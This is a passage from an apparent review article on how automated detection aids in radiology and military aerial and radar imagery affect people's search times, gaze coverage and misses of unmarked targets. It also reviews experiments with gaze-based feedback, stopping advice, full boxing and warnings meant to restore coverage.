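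That study does give a rough idea of how searching less after a negative report could affect cancer detection. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. If no radiologist had read any of these, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI. With an aid that accurate, radiologists could shorten their searches of normal-tagged mammograms and still find more cancers overall than without it. They would miss the few cancers that only a person would have caught, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each missed cancer does.

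AI can also speed up reading for reasons unrelated to negative reports. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, the median reading time with AI fell from 202 to 112 seconds on normal mammograms and even more, from 221 to 101 seconds, on mammograms with cancer. If readers had sped up only because the AI reassured them that nothing was there, their times on mammograms with cancer should have fallen little or not at all. The AI probably helped them locate and assess lesions quickly, or changed how they approached the whole task.

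### Studies that found no shortening

Aids made no significant difference to overall search time in the letter experiments by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, in the Dutch mammography study that RSNA describes, or across all bags in the luggage experiment.

*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports that the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a health-screening service introduced AI. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the radiologist and the type of finding.

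Normal X-rays also took longer to read with AI in that study, whereas Shin and colleagues found the opposite with software from the same developer. The article gives the increase as 0.2 seconds per case, but this is doubtful because the baseline in the statistical model is 3.48, which can't be in seconds if the median reading took at least 14 seconds. If the model used the logarithm of reading time, 0.2 would mean normal X-rays took about a fifth longer.

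Shin and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because one study took place in a general hospital and the other in health screening, and because their own software was newer and displayed more detail about each type of lesion. Radiologists may also need time to get used to a new aid before a result of no findings reassures them. Neither study tested these explanations. It is therefore uncertain whether AI shortens or lengthens the reading of normal chest X-rays, and the effect may depend on the setting.

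The findings of no overall change are easier to reconcile with shorter searches after negative reports. If half of the images in a study carry a mark, the reduction Shin and colleagues found would average about one second per image. In the Dutch study, a 1.4-second difference in the other direction was not statistically significant, so an average reduction of one second would probably have gone undetected. Longer readings of marked images could also cancel out shorter readings of the rest.

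That argument only shows that these averages could hide the effect, not that the effect was there. An aid that rarely reports "no target" would also give people few chances to stop early. To settle the matter, researchers would have to report search times separately for empty images on which the aid reported no target, and compare them with times for the same images when people received no report. Randomly hiding the aid's output on some images would allow this comparison without the differences in case mix that affect the hospital studies. Researchers could also do this in aerial image analysis, where they could plant a few known targets that the aid had missed and check whether the searches that missed them were the shorter ones.

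## Gaze and missed targets in military sensor and aerial imagery

By 1980, military researchers were testing whether automated marks on radar images helped people find vehicles and missile sites. Most of their experiments recorded answers and response times but not gaze, so we have to infer where people looked. Some researchers did use eye trackers. Nicoll and Hsu (1995), in *A Search for Understanding*, analysed eye-tracker data from military target searches. Maltz and Shinar (2003), in *New Alternative Methods of Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition*, studied how people behave when an aid marks possible targets. But gaze recordings of people using an aid on this kind of imagery are still scarce.

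### Four boxes on a radar image

In the 1990s the US Air Force wanted software to help aircrews find mobile missile launchers. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested such an aid on real radar images but did not record gaze. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. The picture looks a little like an aerial photograph, but a launcher was only about 10 pixels long in an image 480 pixels across.

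Twelve volunteers from an Air Force base, none with operational radar experience, had to find and click on the Scud launcher in each of 180 images. Every image also contained a van and a truck that resembled the launcher. The volunteers searched each image twice, once with four boxes placed by the automated aid and once without them.

Overall, people located the launcher in 79% of the images and took about 5.5 seconds, with or without the boxes. The boxes made people more confident, especially on the most cluttered ground, where average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale while accuracy stayed at 62% to 63%.

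The results look different when we separate the images by where the boxes were:

| Position of the four boxes | Launcher located | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes (all 180 images) | 79% | 5.5 s |
| None on a vehicle | 71% | 8.3 s |
| Two on the launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s |
| Three on the launcher, truck and van | 88% | 4.2 s |

See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose marks are all false is worse than no aid, but they compared accuracy on the 60 images that had only false boxes with accuracy on all 180 images without boxes, rather than on the same 60 without boxes. The boxes came from a real detection algorithm, and the images in which it failed to pick out any vehicle may have been harder for people too. Differences in difficulty alone could have produced accuracies of 71%, 80% and 88% on the three sets of images, which average about 80%.

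The images clearly differed between the three sets. On open ground, people located every launcher when no vehicle had a box, but only 86% when all three vehicles had one, and a box on the launcher can hardly have made it harder to find. Everyone had also searched the same images without boxes, so splitting those answers into the same three sets would show how much harm the false boxes did.

The same objection applies to the longer times with false boxes. These times also can't show whether an aid makes people give up sooner, because every image contained a launcher and nobody could answer "absent".

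See and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which the number of false marks varied. In one from 1986, people picked out the right target 67% of the time without an aid. With an aid, they did so 93% of the time when there were no false marks, 90% when there was one per image, and 67% when there were three. This fits the idea that checking false marks uses up time. But people may instead have trusted the marks less, because when an aid marks the target and three other things, each mark has only a 25% chance of being right.

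In the 1980 experiment, participants found more than four false marks distracting. They also found it disconcerting when there were too few.

### Drone video with hundreds of vehicles

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) tested an aid that marked targets in simulated video from small drones. Eighteen Air Force staff watched one, two or four videos at a time. Each five-minute flight passed 250 parked vehicles, and the ten targets were sport-utility vehicles with their tailgates open. A third of the staff had no aid, a third had an aid that marked six of the ten targets, and a third had an aid that marked nine.

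| Aid | Targets found | Highest possible miss rate for unmarked targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | – |
| Marks 60% of targets | 94.6% | 14% |
| Marks 90% of targets | 94.4% | 56% |

The researchers did not record gaze or report hits separately for marked and unmarked targets, but we can calculate the limits in the last column. With the better aid, people missed 5.6% of all targets, and 10% of targets were unmarked. If people found every marked target, they missed 56% of the unmarked ones, which is the upper limit. The overall hit rate is therefore compatible with a large loss in detection of unmarked targets.

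With the weaker aid, the six participants missed at most 14% of the unmarked targets, compared with about 5% of all targets in the group with no aid. That rules out a loss as large as the 25-percentage-point fall in hit rate in the first letter experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe. But these targets were so easy to find that there was little for an aid to improve or disrupt. The participants also had to watch every screen whether or not it showed a mark, as Carretta and colleagues point out, so the marks probably did not change how they searched. They could not end the search early either, because each video ran for a fixed time.

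### Following a wrong cue and missing an uncued threat

A head-mounted display can show a cue on top of the wearer's view. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues found that an arrow that always pointed to the target cut the average search time from 10.2 to 4.9 seconds.

A wrong or incomplete cue can lead to two kinds of mistake. An analyst might accept a shed as a truck because the aid marked it, or might attend to the marked places and overlook a more important vehicle elsewhere. Only the second involves neglecting the unmarked parts of the scene.

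Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and others studied automated cues in a series of military simulations. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target cuing in visual search*, varied how closely the cue was tied to the outside world and how much people expected each target. In a later experiment by Yeh and Wickens, soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time, on either a handheld or a head-mounted display. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, report that the head-mounted cue helped more than the handheld one when it was right and did more harm when it pointed to a non-target. Head-mounted cues also made people less likely to detect uncued high-priority threats.

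One explanation is attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the cued place and neglect the rest of the scene. Another, which Warden and colleagues mention in their earlier paper, is that the display's symbols clutter the view and hide small targets. Detection rates alone can't separate these explanations. Tunnelling should have kept people's eyes near the cue, whereas with clutter they could have looked straight at the threat and still failed to see it.

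The 2023 experiment examined the other mistake, following a wrong cue. Fifty-six students wore headsets and searched a room for one of 48 models made from toy blocks. They had an arrow, a small map, a picture of the target or no cue. For half the students, a similar model replaced the target in 17% of searches, and any arrow or map pointed to the replacement. The correct response in those searches was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

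| Cue | Correct when the target was there | Correct when a lookalike replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

The fall from 89% to 13% overstates the harm done by the arrow, because the lookalikes would have fooled some students anyway. Students who saw a picture of the real target instead of an arrow got only 43% of the faulty searches right. The 30-point gap between the two cues is a better estimate of the effect of being pointed to the wrong object. Even that may be too large, because the students with a picture did not have to remember what the target looked like.

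When students followed a wrong arrow, they answered after 11 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds when they correctly rejected it. The wrong arrow therefore ended many searches early, but because students chose a false target, not because they decided there was nothing to find. They had to look directly at a model to select it, so they had looked at the lookalike they chose. For an analyst of aerial images, the equivalent error would be a false alarm.

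Even with 17% of searches faulty, overall accuracy with the arrow works out at about 76%, compared with 65% without a cue. The headset tracked gaze so that students could select objects by looking at them, but the researchers judged the cues by speed and accuracy.

In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) tested whether people follow wrong cues and whether cues make them miss other targets. The three experiments used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected but more important one, which never was. They tended to follow wrong cues blindly. The evidence that cues made them miss the important target is weaker, since Warden reports only a trend.

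### Soldiers' gaze in a moving scene

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) recorded the gaze of forty American soldiers as they guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them, and they had to decide from the pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows. In two of the three blocks, a target recognition aid marked the approaching figure with a box or a soft glow. It also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

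Overall, the soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and the marks had no clear effect on how often or how quickly they noticed these civilians. If marks cause tunnelling, the soldiers should have missed more of them when the aid was on.

The task made this kind of loss unlikely, though. The civilian kept moving and appeared in about 80% of the trials, always in one of the same four windows, so the soldiers had good reason to keep checking. They spent 21% of their time looking at the windows. The marks also didn't make them look at the approaching figure any sooner, probably because he too appeared in one of only four places and they usually looked at him within a second. Without that effect on gaze, the experiment couldn't show whether marks that attract gaze make people miss things elsewhere.

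One result hinted that the soft glow made soldiers miss more civilians. Some of the civilians appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. When that figure had the glow, soldiers reported 81% of those civilians, compared with 90% of those who appeared regardless of where the soldier was looking. This was one of many comparisons, and the boxes showed no such difference, so the result needs repeating. Several soldiers also complained that the glow was uncomfortable to look at.

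The soldiers looked at the window civilian in only 58% of the trials in which one appeared. They reported the civilian 98% of the time when they looked and 72% of the time when they didn't, so about a third of their correct reports came without a direct look. People can notice movement far from the centre of gaze, so measuring coverage in video by drawing a small circle around each fixation would badly underestimate how much of the scene the soldiers were monitoring.

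### How trained radar analysts search without an aid

Few of the people in these experiments searched images for a living. Research at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States can help show how much that matters. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded the gaze of eight professional radar analysts, eight people who worked with radar images but did not normally search them, and eight novices. Each person searched 20 scenes for particular kinds of change on the ground, viewing a radar image of each scene beside a second image that showed what had changed over time. Half the scenes contained a target, and nobody had an aid.

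| | Analysts | Experienced non-analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Average response time | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time to first look at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of fixations in the target area | 38.9% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Estimated time in the target area | 3.7 s | 3.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Estimated time elsewhere | 5.8 s | 10.8 s | 18.5 s |

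The last two rows are rough estimates from the figures above them. They are based on using the share of fixations as a share of time, and on average response times that include scenes without a target. All three groups seem to have spent just under four seconds on the target area, and the analysts were faster because they spent much less time on everything else.

By that measure, an analyst's ordinary search resembles what we would expect from a novice whose aid had drawn attention away from the unmarked regions. The analysts looked at less of the image than the novices but were right more often, so low coverage alone is poor evidence that an aid has made someone careless.

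The groups also differed in what attracted their eyes. Matzen and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how much each part of an image stands out because of contrast and similar properties. Novices looked more at the target area when it stood out more. How much it stood out accounted for 71% of the variation between scenes for the novices, but only 2% for the analysts. Radar shadows, for example, are conspicuous but rarely useful, and the analysts largely ignored them. These comparisons used ten scenes, and the one for shadows included only three analysts and three novices.

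A bright box on a dark image is conspicuous too. If novices look at marks mainly because they stand out, experiments with students may exaggerate how strongly marks would attract an analyst's gaze. But an analyst also has a reason to look at a mark, because it carries information and a shadow mostly doesn't. The experienced mammogram readers in Nottingham also knew where cancers tend to be, and they still found far fewer of the cancers their AI had missed. The Sandia experiments included no marks, so we can't use them to determine which comparison fits better.

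The analysts' advantage in accuracy did not extend to searching for letters. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, a paper on the same 24 people, reports that analysts and novices were equally accurate when looking for a T among Ls (83% each), although the analysts were faster (3.5 seconds compared with 4.7). In the radar images, the analysts were more accurate by more than 17 percentage points.

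Results from students may not carry over to analysts. In a display of letters, the target can be anywhere, so a mark is often the searcher's best guide. Analysts, however, already have a search routine that works. Marks might therefore help them less and do less harm when missing, or they might displace that routine. The effect of professional experience also varies by field. Matzen and colleagues contrast their analysts with airport security officers in an earlier study, who were more accurate than novices at general search tasks but slower.

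### From X-rays to aerial images

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no gaze study of analysts using AI detections in satellite or drone imagery, though journals and government reports may contain one. The nearest match was *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), which tracked the gaze of people commanding simulated drone missions. Its system flashed a warning when something needed attention and the commander was not looking at the relevant part of the display. But the commanders were watching a map and a timeline, not searching images for hidden targets.

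For now, predictions about image analysts have to rely on radiology. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over than its size. Students looking for letters and professionals reading mammograms both did worse on targets that an otherwise useful aid had left unmarked, so image analysts probably would too. How much worse they would do depends on several conditions that differ between radiology and image analysis.

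Each image in the 1997 radar experiment showed a square of ground only about 585 metres across. Covering an area of 10 by 10 kilometres would take about 290 such images. At 5.5 seconds each, the search would last 27 minutes, and four boxes per image would give nearly 1,200 boxes. Unfiltered software might produce many more. The algorithm in that experiment flagged up to 51 places in a single image, and the researchers showed only the four strongest because people dislike having more.

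With that much ground to cover, an analyst may be tempted to zoom in on one mark after another and never display the ground in between. A radiologist looking at a marked spot on a mammogram still has the rest of the breast on the screen and may notice something at the edge of vision. In the analyst's zoomed-out view, the marks may be visible when the vehicles are too small to recognise, so the marks become the main guide to where to zoom in. Marks could therefore reduce detection of unmarked targets more than they do in mammography. By logging which parts of the image appeared on the screen and at what magnification, researchers could check whether analysts skip the ground between marks without needing an eye tracker.

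In live video, as in the flights through the colon, viewers can't make up time spent on a false mark. In another experiment by Carretta and colleagues, 24 Air Force staff watched real drone footage and were more likely to detect targets that stayed on screen longer (a correlation of 0.70). Watching several feeds leaves even less time for each target. In the simulated flights, four videos together showed 1,000 vehicles in five minutes, or more than three a second, which is about as fast as people make fixations. The hit rate fell from 97.5% with one video to 91% with four.

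Military vehicles also tend to travel together, so a mark on the wrong vehicle can still be useful. In the 1997 experiment, people located the launcher more often when boxes marked all three vehicles than when they marked only the launcher and the truck. The images differed, which could explain the result, but the row of marked vehicles could also have helped people tell which bright patch was the launcher. But an analyst who has already found three marked vehicles may be less inclined to look for an unmarked fourth. Adamo and colleagues describe how people miss second targets even without an aid.

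Unlike a tumour, an enemy can try to avoid detection by learning what the software misses. The radar experiments barely tested this. In the 1997 images, the vehicles had no camouflage nets, stood where vegetation did not hide them, and always faced north. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, by See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), came a little closer. Ten people searched 1,560 simulated radar images without an aid. They were worse at detecting a launcher when it was end-on to the radar or in heavy clutter, both of which an enemy could arrange. Placing up to four cargo trucks in the scene did not make them miss more launchers, but the researchers suspect that the trucks looked too different from the launchers to work as decoys.

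Hiding targets could also make an unflagged image much more likely to contain one, without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, an aid that caught 90% of trucks left a 1.2% chance of a truck in an unflagged image. If the enemy starts using nets that halve the aid's hit rate to 45%, that chance rises to 6.4% (55 trucks in 865 unflagged images). By Fanshawe's rule with a 1% stopping level, the analyst should then search 85% of each unflagged image instead of 18%. But the only visible change would be that the aid flags fewer images, which could just as easily mean there are fewer trucks.

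An analyst may never find out about these misses. Feedback is slow in radiology too, but a missed cancer usually grows until somebody finds it, and researchers can then go back to the earlier image. A missed vehicle can drive away, and See and colleagues note that a mobile launcher can move within three to five minutes of firing. They also note that there was no evidence that any Iraqi mobile Scud launcher had been destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. With so little feedback, an analyst who had begun to search too little would have no obvious reason to change.

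## Attempts to restore coverage

Showing people the parts of an image they haven't looked at, before they give up searching, has mostly failed to reduce misses. The psychologists who tried this expected it to work. If people miss targets in places they never looked at, pointing out those places should help, and an eye tracker can find them during the search, which people can't do reliably from memory.

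### How a display can show the gaps

A display is gaze-contingent if what appears on it depends on where the viewer is looking. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 4* gives several examples, such as showing readers only the text near their point of gaze. To show search coverage, the software repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the latest gaze position and detects whether the eyes have paused.
2. It adds the length of the pause to a running total for that part of the image.
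3. It shades or reveals each part according to its total.

Some systems wait until the searcher has answered, then show the parts with the lowest totals and allow a second answer.

Drew and Williams tested both kinds in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. In one version, an invisible grid divided the image into 24 cells. While the viewer held down a key, a translucent red layer covered the image, strongest over cells the viewer had not looked at and fainter over cells the viewer had looked at for longer.

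Even perfect feedback of this kind could help only with search errors, where the person never looked at the target. Suppose people find 70 of 100 targets, and feedback then makes them look at every target they had skipped. If they recognise those as often as the other targets they look at, the hit rate depends on how many of the 30 misses were search errors:

| Share of misses that were search errors | Targets never looked at | Hit rate after looking at all of them |
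|---|---|---|
| One third | 10 | 70 ÷ 90 = 78% |
| Half | 15 | 70 ÷ 85 = 82% |
| 80% | 24 | 70 ÷ 76 = 92% |

The real gain would probably be smaller, because skipped targets may be harder to recognise than average. There should still be plenty of room for improvement in the laboratory, since Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, cite earlier work in which 75% to 85% of misses were search errors.

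### Circling the places that held the gaze

An early successful attempt showed people where they had looked longest. In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski recorded readers' gaze on chest X-rays, circled every area where it had rested for more than a second, and let the readers look again. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) explain the reasoning in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*. Readers had looked for a long time at about 65% of the tumours they missed. Their gaze rested on missed tumours for 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds on healthy places. The circles therefore gave readers a second chance to correct decision errors, but did not help them find tumours they had never looked at.

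When readers took a second look with circles based on their gaze data, correct reports of tumours rose by 20% and false ones fell by 27%, compared with a second look without circles. But when the same researchers later circled likely places without using gaze data, performance improved by about as much (21%). The circles may have helped by separating a faint tumour from the anatomy around it. If so, readers did not need to know where they had looked.

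In one of the 1993 experiments, trainee radiologists also detected tumours outside the circle less well than those inside it. Similarly, people using automated marks detect unmarked targets less well than marked ones.

Donovan, Manning and Crawford, in *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, later showed people their whole eye path on a chest X-ray, with larger circles for longer fixations. Their 40 participants ranged from experts to people with no medical background, and half had a second look without this feedback. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3% with feedback, mostly because the least experienced radiography students improved by 8.4%. But students at the same level who only had a second look improved by 5.3%, and each of these groups had only five people, so the feedback itself may have added little.

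The experts did not benefit. In an earlier study of wrist fractures by Donovan and colleagues, experts did worse after seeing their own eye movements.

### Two disappointing sets of experiments

Drew and Williams had 109 people look for a small, faint shape, usually hidden in an outdoor scene. In the first three of their six experiments, people could switch on a red layer whenever they liked. It did not make them more accurate or faster, even if they used it often. In the fourth experiment, people had no choice about the display, in which grey rectangles covered the scene and cleared only where they looked. Searches took much longer, but people found no more targets.

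In the fifth experiment, after people had answered, a second screen showed only the ten cells they had looked at the least, and they could change their answer. People found 80% of targets with this feedback and 71% without it, and false alarms fell from 5% to 2%. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with targets in half the images instead of a quarter (people found 87% of targets in one condition and 86% in the other).

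Drew and Williams think the benefit in the fifth experiment was probably a fluke. The second screen included the target in only about 8% of the images that had one, and people found 46% of those targets. Even if the second screen led to all of those finds, it could account for only about four of the nine extra percentage points. In the other five experiments, the results were about five times as likely if feedback made no difference as if it did.

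Peltier and Becker got more mixed results from students searching for rare targets, which appeared in 10% of the images. In three experiments, the students looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes that the software had divided into 48 rectangles. In the fourth, they looked for a T among Ls, with one letter in each rectangle.

| Type of feedback | Target | Hit rate without and with feedback | Time to answer "absent" without and with feedback |
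|---|---|---|---|
| Dim rectangles brighten when looked at | Waldo | 65.3%, 75.5% | 30.8 s, 37.8 s |
| Rectangles turn grey after a look | Waldo | 65.9%, 53.4% | 29.8 s, 19.4 s |
| Dim rectangles brighten automatically, one by one | Waldo | 71.0%, 59.1% | 28.1 s, 28.0 s |
| Rectangles turn grey after a look | T | 34.7%, 32.2% | 5.5 s, 6.4 s |
| Dim rectangles brighten when looked at | T | 34.7%, 36.9% | 5.5 s, 6.9 s |

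Feedback improved accuracy in the first Waldo experiment, reduced it in the next two, and made no significant difference in the letter searches. The evidence for the three Waldo effects is weak, partly because each student saw only nine pictures that contained Waldo.

The first two displays gave students the same information about where they had looked but had opposite effects on how long they searched. When unsearched rectangles were dim, students had to look at each one to see it clearly. When searched rectangles turned grey, students had less reason to go back to them and may have taken a mostly grey picture as a sign they had finished. The way a display shows coverage may therefore affect people more than the information itself.

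### Why feedback may not help

Feedback about gaps sends people away from places they have already looked at, where the target may be. In the fifth experiment by Drew and Williams, the least-inspected cells held the target in only 8% of the images that had one. If people missed 29% of the targets with their first answer, as they did without feedback, those cells held at most about a quarter of the missed targets. The rest were in cells where people had spent more time.

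Peltier and Becker found signs of the same problem. Without feedback, 30% of the students' looks were returns to a rectangle they had already visited. When visited rectangles turned grey, this fell to 13%. Each rectangle contained several figures, so a student might look at one, miss Waldo beside it and never return.

The software may also count too large an area as searched. The rectangles in the Waldo pictures measured 5.7 by 4.7 degrees, so a single fixation in one corner could mark a rectangle as searched even if Waldo was inside it, more than 6 degrees away. A smaller area might work better, but it would need a more accurate eye tracker and would leave more gaps to check. Feedback still didn't help when each rectangle held only one letter, which removed the problem of several figures sharing a rectangle.

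Alternatively, feedback may delay the answer without changing when people stop searching. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people received a "speeding ticket" for answering too quickly. They took longer to answer "absent" but were no more accurate, perhaps because they had already given up and were waiting to avoid a ticket. In the same series of seven experiments, the only method that raised the hit rate for rare targets was to insert short blocks of searches with frequent targets and tell people whether each answer was right. False alarms rose too, so people had probably become more willing to answer "present" rather than better at searching.

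Feedback can also be distracting. In *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control*, people controlled a device with their eyes. Some found it helpful to see their gaze position on the screen, but others found it distracting because the displayed position did not quite match where they felt they were looking, and their eyes chased it. That task was not a search, but shading that appears in slightly the wrong place could have a similar effect.

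Poor memory for where they have already looked may also hinder searchers less than it seems. Drew and Williams cite an experiment by Dickinson and Zelinsky in which non-targets vanished once people had looked at them. People could no longer waste time rechecking these items, but they did no better than without this help.

### Advice on when to move on

*Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses gaze data to help people decide when to stop searching simulated aerial imagery. It tells them when further looking is unlikely to improve their answer. Participants had to decide whether a slowly rotating overhead view contained a person and, if so, whether the person was holding a weapon.

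The researchers first measured how visible these targets were. Thirteen people kept their eyes still while a person appeared 1 to 15 degrees from where they were looking, for between 0.1 and 1.6 seconds. Another 11 searched freely for up to 3.2 seconds. For each combination of zoom and clutter, Deza and colleagues then fitted a curve showing how the ability to detect the target improves with time:

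detectability after x seconds = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

Here a is the highest level people reach, and b is how quickly they approach it. If b were 1, people would reach 63% of that level after one second, 86% after two and 95% after three, so a fourth second would add little.

A second curve of the same form used the number of eye movements instead of time. A third took account of where the fixations fell, using the measurements of how visible a target is at each distance from fixation. Location matters because someone can spend several seconds and make many eye movements in one corner of the image.

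During a search, the system used all three curves to estimate how accurate the person's answer would be. A red signal meant that the person should keep exploring. Once all three estimates were close enough to their maximum, a green signal meant that the person should move on. This threshold was fairly loose because the rule allowed for uncertainty in the curves. For example, if a curve had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the signal could turn green when the estimate was still almost 8 points below its maximum.

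People who tried to move on too early briefly saw a map of the cluttered areas they had inspected least. They could ignore this advice and answer at any time.

Eighteen new participants worked for 20 minutes with the system and 20 minutes without it, half of them in each order:

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Average search time per image | 2.88 s | 1.94 s |
| People found | 96.4% | 96.9% |
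| Weapons found | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Images completed in 20 minutes | 54 | 58 |

Search time fell by about a third, although the paper also reports a smaller average difference of 0.31 seconds, which is inconsistent with its own statistics. No change in accuracy was significant. For weapons, the published figures are compatible with a change in accuracy between a loss of about 3 percentage points and a gain of about 9, so a large loss is unlikely.

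The number of completed images rose by only 7%. At 54 images in 20 minutes, each image took about 22 seconds, and most of that time went to rating confidence and other steps outside the search. An analyst who spends most of the time searching would gain more from the same advice.

The system saved time mainly by discouraging unnecessary searching. In searches long enough for the signal to turn green, people continued for an average of 2.7 seconds after that point without the system and 1.1 seconds with it. This reduction does not show that the system helped people find targets they would otherwise have missed.

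The system would also be hard to use on real imagery. Half of the test images contained a person, and the researchers supplied the correct zoom and clutter settings and had measured this target's visibility in advance. An analyst looking for several kinds of vehicle would need a separate visibility curve for each, and the system would have to wait for the least visible kind.

### Boxes around everything

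Li, Wolfe and Hulleman had more success at reducing misses by putting a yellow box around all 24 letters in a display, whether or not one of them was a T. In both of their eye-tracking experiments, students missed fewer of the faintest Ts when the letters had boxes. The boxes did not significantly reduce misses of clearer Ts, which students rarely missed anyway.

The gaze recordings suggest how the boxes helped. Without boxes, students' gaze stayed farther from the faintest Ls than from slightly clearer ones, as if they had not noticed them. With boxes, their gaze came closer to the faintest Ls. Their fixations also became shorter, perhaps because they no longer had to work out exactly where each letter was.

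Li and colleagues had earlier tried to move people's attention around the display with a yellow dot that appeared at random positions for half a second, and with a window that spiralled across the display. Neither helped. Unlike the boxes, these prompts did not show people where there was something to inspect.

The boxes had no significant effect on how long students took to find the T when half of the displays had them, but when only a quarter did, students took longer to find the clearer Ts. Boxes had also slowed people down in an earlier online experiment in which a quarter of the displays had them. The researchers suspect that the slowdown is partly a novelty effect. Boxes can also slow a search by drawing attention to faint non-targets that people would otherwise skip.

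These results suggest that marks lead people to neglect unmarked items mainly when only some items are marked. In the letter experiments by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, the lack of a mark was a reason to ignore a letter, but that reason disappears when every letter has a box. At least 23 of the 24 boxes were around non-targets, yet people found more Ts, so false marks are not necessarily harmful in themselves. But Li and colleagues did not test selective marks, so none of their boxed displays had an unmarked target. A direct test would use the same displays with boxes around all the letters, around only the letters most likely to be targets, and around none.

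Software for aerial images would first have to find everything that might be a target. An aid could box every vehicle-sized object instead of only the most suspicious ones, but a truck the software missed would still have no box, and analysts might then be even less likely to look there. Hundreds of boxes could also hide small details or overwhelm analysts.

Another way to ensure that people see the whole image is to show it in pieces. Diaz and colleagues had students look for the one C among 24 that faced a different way from the rest. Students saw either the whole display for 3.6 seconds or its 24 parts one after another in the centre of the screen, for the same total time (150 milliseconds each). They could not stop early in either case. Students found 70% of the targets when they saw the parts in sequence and 63% when they saw the whole display.

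The researchers also found a benefit in Waldo pictures, partly because students became more willing to answer "present". They attribute the benefit to saving time that people otherwise waste on eye movements. That would explain the difference from Peltier and Becker's automatic display, in which parts of the picture brightened in place and students had to move their eyes to follow.

The method may be useful mainly when time is very short. In a pilot study, 12 people searched the whole image with no time limit. They took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88% of the targets. Cutting an aerial image into pieces would also remove the surroundings that help an analyst interpret it, such as a track leading into a wood.

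### Warning people about the aid

A simpler approach is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson tested this in three experiments with about 40 people each, reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. The task was much the same as in Kunar's earlier mammogram experiments, with boxes marking 60% of the targets. Half the participants read about the benefits of the boxes and the other half read about the risks.

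A mild warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference. In the second experiment, one group read a stronger warning, which said that the boxes were often wrong and told them to ignore the boxes, while the other group read an instruction to use them. When the box was in the wrong place, people who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers and made fewer false alarms. They did not miss significantly more of the cancers that had a correct box, which suggests that they had not managed to ignore the boxes completely.

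The evidence that the warning reduced misses is fairly weak, because the results were only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none. In the third experiment, where 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer instead of 50%, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

However, the count of misses could understate the benefit of the strong warning, because mistaking the contents of a false box for a cancer can count as a hit. People who got the strong warning made this mistake less often on healthy images, so they probably also had fewer accidental hits. They may therefore have found more of the real cancers than the count of misses indicates.

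People with the strong warning did not search for longer. In the second experiment, they took 1.6 seconds per mammogram on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for the other group. If they looked at more of the unmarked areas, they must have spent less time on the boxes. They could also have looked in the same places but trusted the boxes less. Kunar and Watson did not record gaze, so we can't tell which happened.

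The comparison also does not show how a realistic warning would affect search. One group read instructions to use the boxes and the other read instructions to ignore them, so either instruction could explain the difference. A hospital or army that has bought an aid is unlikely to tell its staff to ignore it. It could tell them which targets the aid tends to miss, which would give them a reason to search particular places, but these experiments did not test such advice.

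### Combining gaze data with an aid

Drew and Williams, Peltier and Becker, and Deza and colleagues all tested searches in which no aid marked likely targets, so their results don't show whether feedback could restore coverage that people lose because of marks. Feedback might work better in that case, since searchers who neglect the unmarked areas have larger gaps to fill.

Deza and colleagues propose that their system could estimate from a person's gaze whether the marks were making them stop searching too early, and then advise them to continue. They also suggest storing the estimated chance of a missed target with each image, so that a second person could check the images with the highest chance. This would avoid distracting the first searcher and would help even if that person had already decided to stop. Both ideas are proposals, but tests have shown that the system saves time in searches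 without marks.

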